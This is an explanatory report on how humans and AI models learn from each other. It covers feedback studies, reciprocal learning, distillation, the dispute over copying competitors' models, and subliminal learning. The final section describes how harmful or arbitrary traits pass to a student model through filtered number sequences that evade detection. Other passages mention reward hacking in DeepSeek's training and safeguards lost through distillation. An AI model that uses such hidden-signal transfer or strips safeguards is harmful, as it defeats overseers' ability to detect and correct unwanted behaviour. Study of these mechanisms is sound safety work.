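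## Teams in which the person and the machine both learn

Most AI advice, unlike a computer-checked proof, comes without confirmation that it is correct, so people who use it regularly need to learn when it is right.

Suppose a doctor and an AI examine the same 100 scans for a tumour. Both are right about 55 of them, only the AI is right about 25, only the doctor is right about 15, and both are wrong about 5. Alone, the doctor scores 70 and the AI 80. They disagree on 40 scans. If the doctor settles these disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair scores 75 on average, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI, the doctor has to pick the right answer in more than 25 of the 40 disagreements. If she could always tell who was right, the pair would score 95. Researchers call it human–AI synergy when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

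### Why pairs often do worse than their better member

In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the pair did worse than its better member. Pairs tended to do better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One possible reason is that people give their own judgment too much weight, which does little harm when they are the stronger partner. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, did not lead pairs to outperform their better member.

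Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and argue that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave any participants outcome feedback, which means telling them the correct answer after they make a decision. Without it, the doctor in the example would not find out which disagreements she had settled wrongly, however many scans she saw.

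The table shows the estimated synergy as Hedges' g, the difference in performance between the pair and its better member, measured in standard deviations. Negative values mean the pair did worse.

| What participants received | Number of results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
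| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The clearest result is that pairs did badly when people received explanations but no feedback. When people received both, pairs tended to show synergy, but the interval includes zero and the 24 results come from at most ten studies. The evidence that these two groups differ is somewhat stronger (0.60, interval 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

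Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. For example, an AI might explain that it diagnosed a tumour because of a shadow near the edge of the scan. A doctor who later learns the true diagnosis may discover that this kind of reasoning is often wrong. Without that feedback, the doctor has only a plausible argument for following the advice.

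These comparisons can't show that feedback caused the synergy, because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive it or not. The studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways. If they used weaker AI systems, for instance, they would show more synergy even if participants ignored the feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for another characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the effects stayed in the same direction. This makes the recorded characteristics a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out unrecorded differences.

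The benefit of feedback could also be larger than these estimates, because most studies average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with data on individual cases, people gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful information about its accuracy. Outside the laboratory, such information is often late or incomplete. idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), a press release about the reanalysis, adds that it is unclear how far the results apply to chatbots, which could make personal feedback easier to give.

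Testing people without the AI would not measure this kind of learning, because knowing when to trust an AI is useful only when the AI is there. Researchers would have to test each person and the AI together on new cases after the feedback had stopped.

### Experts and a classifier that correct each other

In reciprocal human–machine learning, the person and the AI are both supposed to get better at a shared task, whereas in other experiments the AI can stay the same while the person learns to use it. The systematic review *Reciprocal learning in human–machine collaboration* (Nixdorf, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) excludes cases where the partners only learn to communicate better with each other. By that standard, a doctor who learns when to trust an AI but gets no better at reading scans has not taken part in reciprocal learning. The idea comes partly from research on human pairs. The position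 paper *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)* (2023) draws on a theory of how two people learn from each other and on Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying in pairs.

The best-known system of this kind is Fusion, which Te'eni and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023). They developed it with experts who monitor online forums for drug trafficking and hacker attacks. The experts and a machine-learning model classify messages and go through repeated cycles:

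1. The model classifies messages and shows the expert its results, with explanations.
2. The expert compares these with her own judgment and gives feedback on the model's classifications.
3. She also reconsiders her own idea of the category, for instance by revising the keywords that she associates with it.
4. The model learns from her feedback and the revised knowledge, and the next cycle begins.

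Suppose the model marks a message as drug dealing because it contains the word "snow". The expert sees that the writer is planning a skiing trip and corrects the model. In another message, the model picks out a slang term she did not know dealers used, and she adds it to her keywords.

Zagalsky, Te'eni and colleagues (2021) studied Fusion in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They found that experts could clearly improve the model's classifications over time, and that the experts came to understand the categories more fully. Te'eni and colleagues later ran two experiments that tracked learning in both the people and the model over eight cycles.

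The evidence that the model improved is easier to interpret, because its classifications can be scored. An expert's understanding can change without improving. If she adds a new slang term to her list, she may catch more dealers or accuse more innocent people, and only testing her on new messages without the model would show which. Showing that the model's feedback helped her would also require a comparison with experts who had classified the same messages without it.

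Fusion also raises the problem of who should do which work. If the model handles most messages better than the expert does, giving it every message produces the best results today but leaves the expert without practice. *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* therefore argues that performance can't be the only basis for dividing tasks when both sides are meant to learn. It proposes that people first decide how much autonomy the machine should have and then delegate tasks as the work goes on.

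### Doctors who train an X-ray model

In *Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction*, Cha (2025) measured learning by both the doctors and the AI, and included a group whose learning was deliberately held back. The participants were 127 doctors who were not radiologists. Some distinguished normal from abnormal chest X-rays, and the others distinguished pneumonia from oedema, a build-up of fluid.

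Each doctor worked with a small neural network for four rounds. In each round, the doctor took a test on a fixed set of 20 images, then studied seven training images for 12 seconds each. About half of the doctors were shown the correct diagnoses with the training images, and the rest were not. Finally, the doctor labelled 30 new images, and the network trained again from scratch with those labels added to its data.

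Both groups started at about the same level. By the last round, doctors who had seen the diagnoses were ahead by 0.77 standard deviations on the first task and 1.01 on the second. The networks they trained were ahead by 0.55 and 1.02. A gap of 1.02 means the average network trained by these doctors did better than about 85 percent of the networks trained by the others. Since Cha assigned the doctors at random, this is good evidence that teaching the doctors improved the networks they trained.

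Cha's experiment is weaker evidence of mutual learning. The doctors studied the correct diagnoses from the dataset, and the network picked the images for labelling at random, so the doctors learned little or nothing that the network had worked out. The knowledge went from the dataset to the doctors and from them to the network. Cha also replaced the doctors with simulated learners, themselves neural networks, which learned but did not noticeably improve the main network. Cha concludes that human learning contributes something distinctive, but a simpler explanation is that the doctors already knew a great deal of medicine.

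*Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing learning in both directions. In three online experiments, people and an AI of similar, moderate ability classified emotions together, and the researchers examined what each had learned from the other. Both could learn effectively, but this did not happen automatically. The type of feedback from the AI and the order of work affected the two sides unequally, and could harm either one. The effects also depended on how inclined people were to question their first intuition. A design that helps the AI learn may therefore do nothing for the person's learning, or may harm it.

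### Volunteers who sort noise

Gravity Spy has applied the idea on a much larger scale. Its volunteers classify images of glitches, which are short bursts of noise in gravitational-wave detector data that can hide or imitate real signals. A classifier first sorts the images. New volunteers practise on a few types that it classifies with high confidence, then move on to more types and less certain cases. The volunteers' labels also train the classifier.

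*Mutual learning in human-AI interaction* (Østerlund, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) explains this design with the zone of proximal development, a term from psychology for tasks that learners can manage with help but not yet alone. The classifier helps by choosing suitable exercises. Unlike AlphaZero's teaching of the grandmasters, this doesn't require any knowledge that the volunteers could not gain themselves.

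The volunteers' work remains useful because the data keep changing. When the detectors produce a new kind of noise, a classifier that had stopped learning would put it in an old category, but volunteers can notice that it does not fit. Østerlund and colleagues report that the design helps volunteers keep learning and keeps the classifier up to date as the data change. To find out how much the volunteers gain from the classifier's progress, researchers would need to compare them with volunteers who practised on images sorted by an old version.

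### Adapting within minutes

Both sides can also adapt in a single session. *Bidirectional Human-AI Learning in Real-Time Disoriented Balancing* (Mannan and Krishnaswamy, 2025) demonstrates this with a task that imitates the disorientation of pilots. A person uses a joystick to keep a virtual pendulum upright. The pendulum appears only as a pattern of dots, half of which jump at random, so the person can see how fast it is falling but not how far it has fallen.

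The person first balances alone, then with an AI that displays arrows when a crash is likely. Next the AI does the balancing, and the person corrects it with the joystick. The system records every moment when the two disagree about the direction and uses the recording to adjust the AI, which takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary laptop. They can repeat this until the AI does well enough.

Mannan and Krishnaswamy show sample plots but no group results. In one plot, a person's movements became steadier when the arrows were on the screen, which shows that the arrows helped but not that the person had learned to balance. The person is also disoriented while correcting the AI, so some of the corrections may be wrong.

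In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with 69 people. Each person and a computer sorted ten shapes into three groups by naming them A, B or C. The person could see a shape's brightness, angle and size, and the computer received its brightness and colour. Neither had enough information to sort the shapes reliably alone. Over 200 turns, they alternated in proposing a name, which the other could accept or reject.

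In the main version, the computer compared how well the proposed name and its current name fitted its own view of the shape. It accepted the proposal with probability

min(1, P(category | proposed name) / P(category | current name)),

where "category" is the group to which the computer privately assigned the shape. If its category has a probability of 0.6 under the proposed name and 0.8 under the current one, it accepts 75 percent of the time. It always accepts a name that fits at least as well. For comparison, a second version accepted every proposal and a third rejected them all, so the third learned nothing from the person.

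Okumura and colleagues calculated how a learner with both sets of information would name the shapes, and measured agreement with this ideal from 0 to 1. The main version of the computer, which weighed each proposal, scored 0.77. The version that accepted every proposal scored 0.72, and the one that rejected every proposal scored 0.47. Accepting proposals therefore clearly helped the computer. But the difference between the first two versions could be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that weighing each proposal works better than accepting them all.

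The people's gains were much less certain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their sorting improved from 0.44 to 0.49 with the main version and from 0.39 to 0.47 with the version that always accepted their suggestions. It fell from 0.34 to 0.32 with the version that always rejected them. No difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant. Having every suggestion rejected is also annoying, which may have affected how hard people tried.

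Sometimes the person adapts mainly to make the machine's task easier. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) describes a classifier that uses signals from a person's body to tell whether they intend to open or close their hand. The person practises producing signals that the classifier can tell apart, and the classifier then trains on these clearer signals. This can make the pair much more effective, but what the person has learned may not help much with a different classifier.

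### An experiment that would isolate the gain

Few studies measure learning on both sides. Nixdorf and colleagues found 72 relevant publications, of which 35 mainly developed concepts and 37 presented use cases or illustrative examples. Most focused on short- or medium-term learning. The experiments described here lasted for a few rounds or a few hours, and those with control groups usually prevented only one side from learning. Such comparisons can show that one side's learning helps, but not that the two sides gain more by learning together.

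To show that, an experiment would have to vary both. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups, with the following invented scores for each pair on a final test:

| | AI stays fixed | AI trains on the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person gets no feedback | 70 | 76 |
| Person gets feedback and explanations | 75 | 85 |

Training the AI adds 6 points when the person gets no feedback and 10 when she does. The extra 4 points are the gain from combining the two kinds of learning. If their effects only added up, the last score would be 81. It could also be lower than 81, because retraining can make what a person knows about the AI out of date. A doctor who has learned to overrule the AI on blurred scans will start introducing errors if an update makes it good at reading them.

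The extra points would not prove that the partners had learned from each other. In some pairs, the AI should train on the same number of answers from a different person. If those pairs do just as well, the AI needed more data, but not specifically from its own partner. Delayed tests of each partner alone would show which of them had improved.

Such an experiment would have to be large, because detecting a combined effect like the 4 points takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large average effect of feedback or retraining alone. Cha had about 30 doctors in each group for each task, which was enough to detect the large effect of showing them the diagnoses but would probably be too few to detect a combined effect.

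## How one model learns from another

An AI model can learn from another model much as it learns from people, by copying its answers or adjusting to its judgments. Unlike a person, a model can also provide an exact probability for every answer it might have given. Distillation trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output of another (the teacher), and its classic form relies on these probabilities. Developers mostly use distillation to make a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one.

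### What a teacher's probabilities contain

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard method. Suppose a teacher network receives a photograph of a dog and gives a score of 5 to "dog", 3 to "wolf" and 0 to "bus". The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the score of answer i, the sum runs over all the answers, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

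| | Dog | Wolf | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Probability at T = 4 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The correct label for a photograph of a dog is "dog", but the teacher model also gives "wolf" a far higher probability than "bus", which shows how the teacher generalises. When the teacher is very confident, the probabilities of the wrong answers are too small to affect training much. Raising the temperature increases these probabilities, so they have more effect on what the student model learns.

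For each example, the teacher and the student both calculate their probabilities at the same raised temperature, and the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Knowledge Distillation for Singing Voice Detection* (2020) gives the usual loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i)).

Here p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q match and grows as they differ more. CE is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Raising T weakens the divergence's effect on the weights by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores it.

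A student might score the same photograph 5 for dog, 0 for wolf and 3 for bus. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.88, exactly as the teacher does, so the loss on the correct label is the same for both. But the divergence at T = 4 is about 0.13, which adds 2.0 to the loss after multiplication by 16 (before weighting by λ), and training will push the student to give "wolf" a higher probability.

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a large one at recognising handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set. The small one made 146 when trained only on correct labels, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general tendency to avoid answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what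 a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

### Probabilities, written answers and corrections

At each step in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. A student model trained to match a teacher's probabilities gets a great deal of information, but the developer needs access to those probabilities, and companies that sell access to their models usually hide them.

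Developers can instead have the teacher write answers and train the student to produce the same text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model in place of the human writer. It works with any teacher that answers questions, but the student learns only from the tokens the teacher produced, not from the probabilities of the alternatives.

Both methods train the student on text it didn't write. When the student generates an answer, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that never occurred in its training. Training on perfect answers doesn't teach it how to recover. If a student has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each token, 87 percent of its 200-token answers will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

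On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then calculates what it would have considered probable at each point in the student's text, including the points after a mistake. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, use the loss

loss = average over the student's answers y of (1/n) × Σ KL( teacher's probabilities after y₁…yₖ₋₁ ‖ student's probabilities after y₁…yₖ₋₁ ),

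where n is the length of the answer and the sum runs over its tokens k. They distilled a teacher with three billion weights into students with between 77 and 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation as they did with older kinds of distillation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems.

The teacher's probabilities for what comes next are of little use unless the student already writes reasonably well. A small student may also be unable to match everything a large teacher does. With the divergence above, it is trained to cover all the continuations the teacher might write, so it may produce some that the teacher almost never would. Reversing the divergence, to KL(student‖teacher), makes the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely continuations, which often improves quality but makes its answers less varied.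 Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task. Several papers from 2026, including *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, study when on-policy distillation helps and when it fails.

### What a student can acquire

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared learning from a teacher with learning by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers used reinforcement learning to train a large model to reason, giving it problems whose answers a program could check. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The researchers developed this model into DeepSeek-R1, which then served as a teacher.

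*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes smaller models trained on 800,000 samples from R1. One of these students, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, or about 22. Another copy of the same base model, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, solved 47.0 percent, or about 14. The smaller model could evidently learn to use methods that it had not discovered by itself. The comparison does not show that distillation takes less computation overall, because someone first had to train the much larger teacher.

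This success seems to contradict a well-known study from two years earlier. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers rated around 70 percent of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem-solving, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. When the researchers asked how one machine-learning algorithm improved on another, the imitator produced a confident overview, a list of differences and a summary, in the same style as ChatGPT's answer, but almost all of the imitator's content was wrong.

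The student models had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability, and the raters did not notice. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in human judgment in their experiments on misleading answers.

Gudibande and colleagues also found two exceptions, which help to explain DeepSeek's result. First, imitation worked well when it targeted a narrow task. A student trained on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT on similar questions. Second, starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding conversations.

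DeepSeek used much stronger base models and concentrated on reasoning. Its samples also contained long worked solutions, whereas the ChatGPT conversations mostly showed finished answers. A student model that sees the steps can learn habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, that apply to many problems. Facts don't carry over like this, since learning the capital of Peru doesn't help with the capital of Chad. DeepSeek's comparison didn't vary these factors separately, so it can't show which mattered most.

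More recent evidence suggests that distilled reasoning carries over quite widely across subjects. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) states that a student distilled from a frontier model can help people do dangerous things in biology or hacking, even when its training data contained little about those subjects. But the teacher's safeguards did not transfer, probably because ordinary answers about programming contain hardly any refusals of dangerous requests. The report does not give details of these experiments, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging others from distilling its models. Still, its claim about reasoning fits DeepSeek's openly published result.

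### Models as judges

A model can also teach by comparing answers, as human raters do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers call this AI feedback. The student model learns from the judging model's preferences and may become better than the judge at the task, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

DeepSeek used AI feedback to make R1 more helpful on questions that no program could check. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, scored pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 of these pairs. Models that judge answers may favour whichever comes first, so the researchers had V3 judge each pair four times, with the order chosen at random, and averaged the scores. They kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed and, because such models may also favour longer answers, made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall.

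As with human raters, averaging reduces random errors but can't correct a preference that the judge shows every time. Using a single model as the judge also replaces many people's differing opinions with one.

DeepSeek found that long training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

AI feedback can also be combined with distillation. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded a student model for summaries that an AI judged accurate, while penalising it for moving away from its teacher's probabilities. This both reduced invented claims in the summaries and improved their quality.

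### When a student surpasses its teacher

A student model can do better than its teacher when something removes the teacher's errors or prevents the student from learning them, but not when it copies the teacher perfectly.

Checking the answers is the most reliable way to keep a teacher model's errors out of the student's training data. If a teacher solves 60 percent of a set of problems and a program discards the failures, the student trains only on solutions with correct answers. DeepSeek filtered its training samples in a similar way. The check has to cover the reasoning too, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty steps. Problems that the teacher never solves also drop out of the data, so the student has to learn those through its own attempts.

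Combining several teachers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, but if they all fail on the same questions, it is right only 80 percent of the time. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One network typically classified 58.9 percent of short stretches of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1 percent. A single student trained on those averaged predictions reached 60.8 percent and took a tenth as much computation to run as the ten teachers together.

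A student can outperform a single teacher, even without an outside check, if the teacher's errors are random, because enough correct examples outweigh them, just as they outweigh human raters' accidental clicks. But if the teacher labels every small dog as a cat, the student can learn the same mistake. Students with the same design as their teacher sometimes surpass it, which *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) calls the "born-again" setting.

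Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested an extreme case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had a weak model label examples and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

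When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, it recovered roughly half the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 would have reached after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak teacher scores 60 and the student would score 90 with correct labels, recovering half the gap means scoring 75. The strong model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. The student recovered more of the gap when the researchers added a loss term that encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where it disagreed with the teacher. It recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

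Later theoretical work explains part of this. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved, for an idealised student that predicts numbers, that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher,

with each quantity measured as an average squared difference. If the teacher's error is 10 and the trained student still disagrees with it by 4, the student's error is at most 6. What the student fails to copy is therefore exactly what it gains. The proof assumes that the student is capable of representing the truth and that any mixture of two rules it could learn is also a rule it could learn. A real student may disagree with its teacher because it is wrong.

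Burns and colleagues also warned that human supervisors may be harder to surpass than weak models are. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so human errors may be unusually easy for them to predict and copy.

### Two networks that teach each other

None of these arrangements is mutual, because the teacher learns nothing. In *Deep Mutual Learning* (2018), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues trained two networks side by side, each starting from different random weights, with no trained teacher. If p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities for the same image, the losses are

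loss₁ = CE₁ + KL(p₂‖p₁) and loss₂ = CE₂ + KL(p₁‖p₂).

When two networks train together, each learns from the correct labels and also shifts its predicted probabilities towards the other's current ones. In image-recognition experiments, networks trained this way became more accurate than the same networks trained alone. Small networks trained together also did better than a small network that learned from a larger, fixed teacher.

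Two untrained networks can help each other learn. Both soon learn the labels, but because they have different starting points, they differ in which wrong answers they rate as most likely. For a certain dog, one might rate "wolf" as the next most likely label and the other "fox", and each passes this extra information to the other.

Without the two CE terms, which compare the networks' predictions with the labels, both networks could reduce their losses to zero by giving every image the same probabilities, without learning to tell the images apart. The labels also give each network some protection against the other's mistakes, though neither can correct errors in the labels.

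### The dispute over copying competitors' models

Since distillation can work from written answers alone, a company can use it on a competitor's product. Large AI companies generally forbid this in their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models, but objects to taking capabilities from another company's model without permission and without its safeguards.

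Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. If so, those customers unknowingly helped train one model on another's answers, and some of them sent confidential data to a company they had not chosen.

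The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the accusations in a joint advisory. They named six Chinese companies, described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depended on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommended penalizing the companies responsible.

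China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US announcements as groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and said that US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The ministry accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures. The comparison with US companies is only partly valid, because Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to use, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

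Some of the US evidence is also weaker than it first appears. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and months after R1's first release. They could have contributed to later versions, but not to the original R1.

How much the Chinese models learned is harder to establish. DeepSeek trained its own student models on 800,000 samples, which shows that far fewer exchanges than Anthropic counted can make a large difference. But not every exchange was used to teach a model, because the companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean data and write software. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, but it does not say how large those gains were. Measuring the effect would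 require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the accused companies have the models and data to do that.

The proposed defences also have drawbacks. The US agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic has instead made its model summarise its reasoning before responding, which gives distillers less reasoning to learn from but also gives honest users less to check an answer against.

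## How traits pass between models through unrelated data

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers can acquire traits unrelated to those answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Owls in number sequences

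The researchers first gave a copy of a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through further training or a system prompt (standing instructions). This copy, the teacher, then did an unrelated task, usually continuing a list of numbers. In an example from Willison (2025), *Subliminal Learning*, the prompt contained 693, 738 and 556, and the teacher added 347 and 982. The researchers discarded any answers that referred to the trait and trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When they asked for a favourite animal, the original GPT-4.1 answered "Dolphin" and the student answered "Owl".

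Student models named owls over 60 percent of the time, compared with about 12 percent for models that had not learned from the teacher that favored owls, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study (2026), number sequences from a teacher with harmful tendencies led students to produce harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. One answer, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, became the headline of a news report by Hughes.

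Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of which model generated them, so the researchers trained control students on numbers from a copy of the model without the trait. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a teacher that preferred cats. The original model chose cats in 3.1 percent of answers, the control student in 2.9 percent, and the student trained on the cat-preferring teacher's numbers in 91.1 percent.

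Cloud and colleagues had other models search the numbers for hints of the trait, but the models found none. Even a model with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its context could not identify the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. The examples had an effect only when a model was trained on them. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, so it depended on their order and not only on which numbers appeared.

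### Why teacher and student have to match

According to Nature Asia, traits passed mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three open models. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences, and each student trained on the 10,000 that seemed most typical of an owl lover according to the student's own probabilities. The table shows how often the students then named owls.

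| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Student models trained on number sequences from a different model learned to predict them almost perfectly, but they did not learn to prefer owls. Traits may sometimes pass between different models, though, since Liu and colleagues cite a study in which they passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' work.

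A smaller experiment shows that a network's starting weights matter as well as its design. Li and colleagues used a network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs that meant nothing. They trained the teacher on digits. The student learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never saw a digit or a label. It still recognised 75 percent of digits when it started from the same random weights as the teacher, but only 9.5 percent, no better than guessing, when it started from different ones.

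### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also moves the student towards the teacher in general. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of numbers (the Jacobian matrix) that gives how much each output on the student's training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the student's first training step as proportional to JᵀJΔ, so with a small positive step size η,

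student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ.

The product of this step with Δ shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data. It moves closer whenever training changed the teacher's outputs on that data. If Δ was a small training step that strengthened a trait, the student's step also strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

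An invented model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its liking for owls equals a, and its tendency to write 347 after a certain list equals a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a from 0 to 1, which also raises its tendency to write 347. The student is trained only to match the teacher's tendency to write 347. Both weights affect this tendency equally, so training changes both by the same amount.

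| | a (liking for owls) | b | a + b (tendency to write 347) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher after owl training | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Student from the shared start, after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Another student, before training | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The same student, after training | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Both students end up writing the number 347 exactly as often as the teacher. The student that had the same starting point as the teacher also picks up half of the teacher's preference for owls, while the other student's preference for owls decreases.

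The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed 100 students through training on the digit task. On 78 percent of steps, the update pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle, yet the students reached 55 percent accuracy on average. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the students learned the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, then, the weak alignment caused the transfer. In similar networks, Zhang and Chen found that students did worse once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point they shared.

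### What carries the trait

The theorem explains why transfer can happen but not how a preference for owls affects a language model's choice of numbers. In 2025 Zur and colleagues suggested that entangled tokens were the cause. A model has too few internal dimensions to adjust the probabilities of all its tokens independently, so making "owl" more likely might also make "087" more likely, and vice versa. But Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still passed when they left entangled tokens out of the training. They also found that most of the signal came from the small fraction of positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. This doesn't explain what the student learns from those positions.

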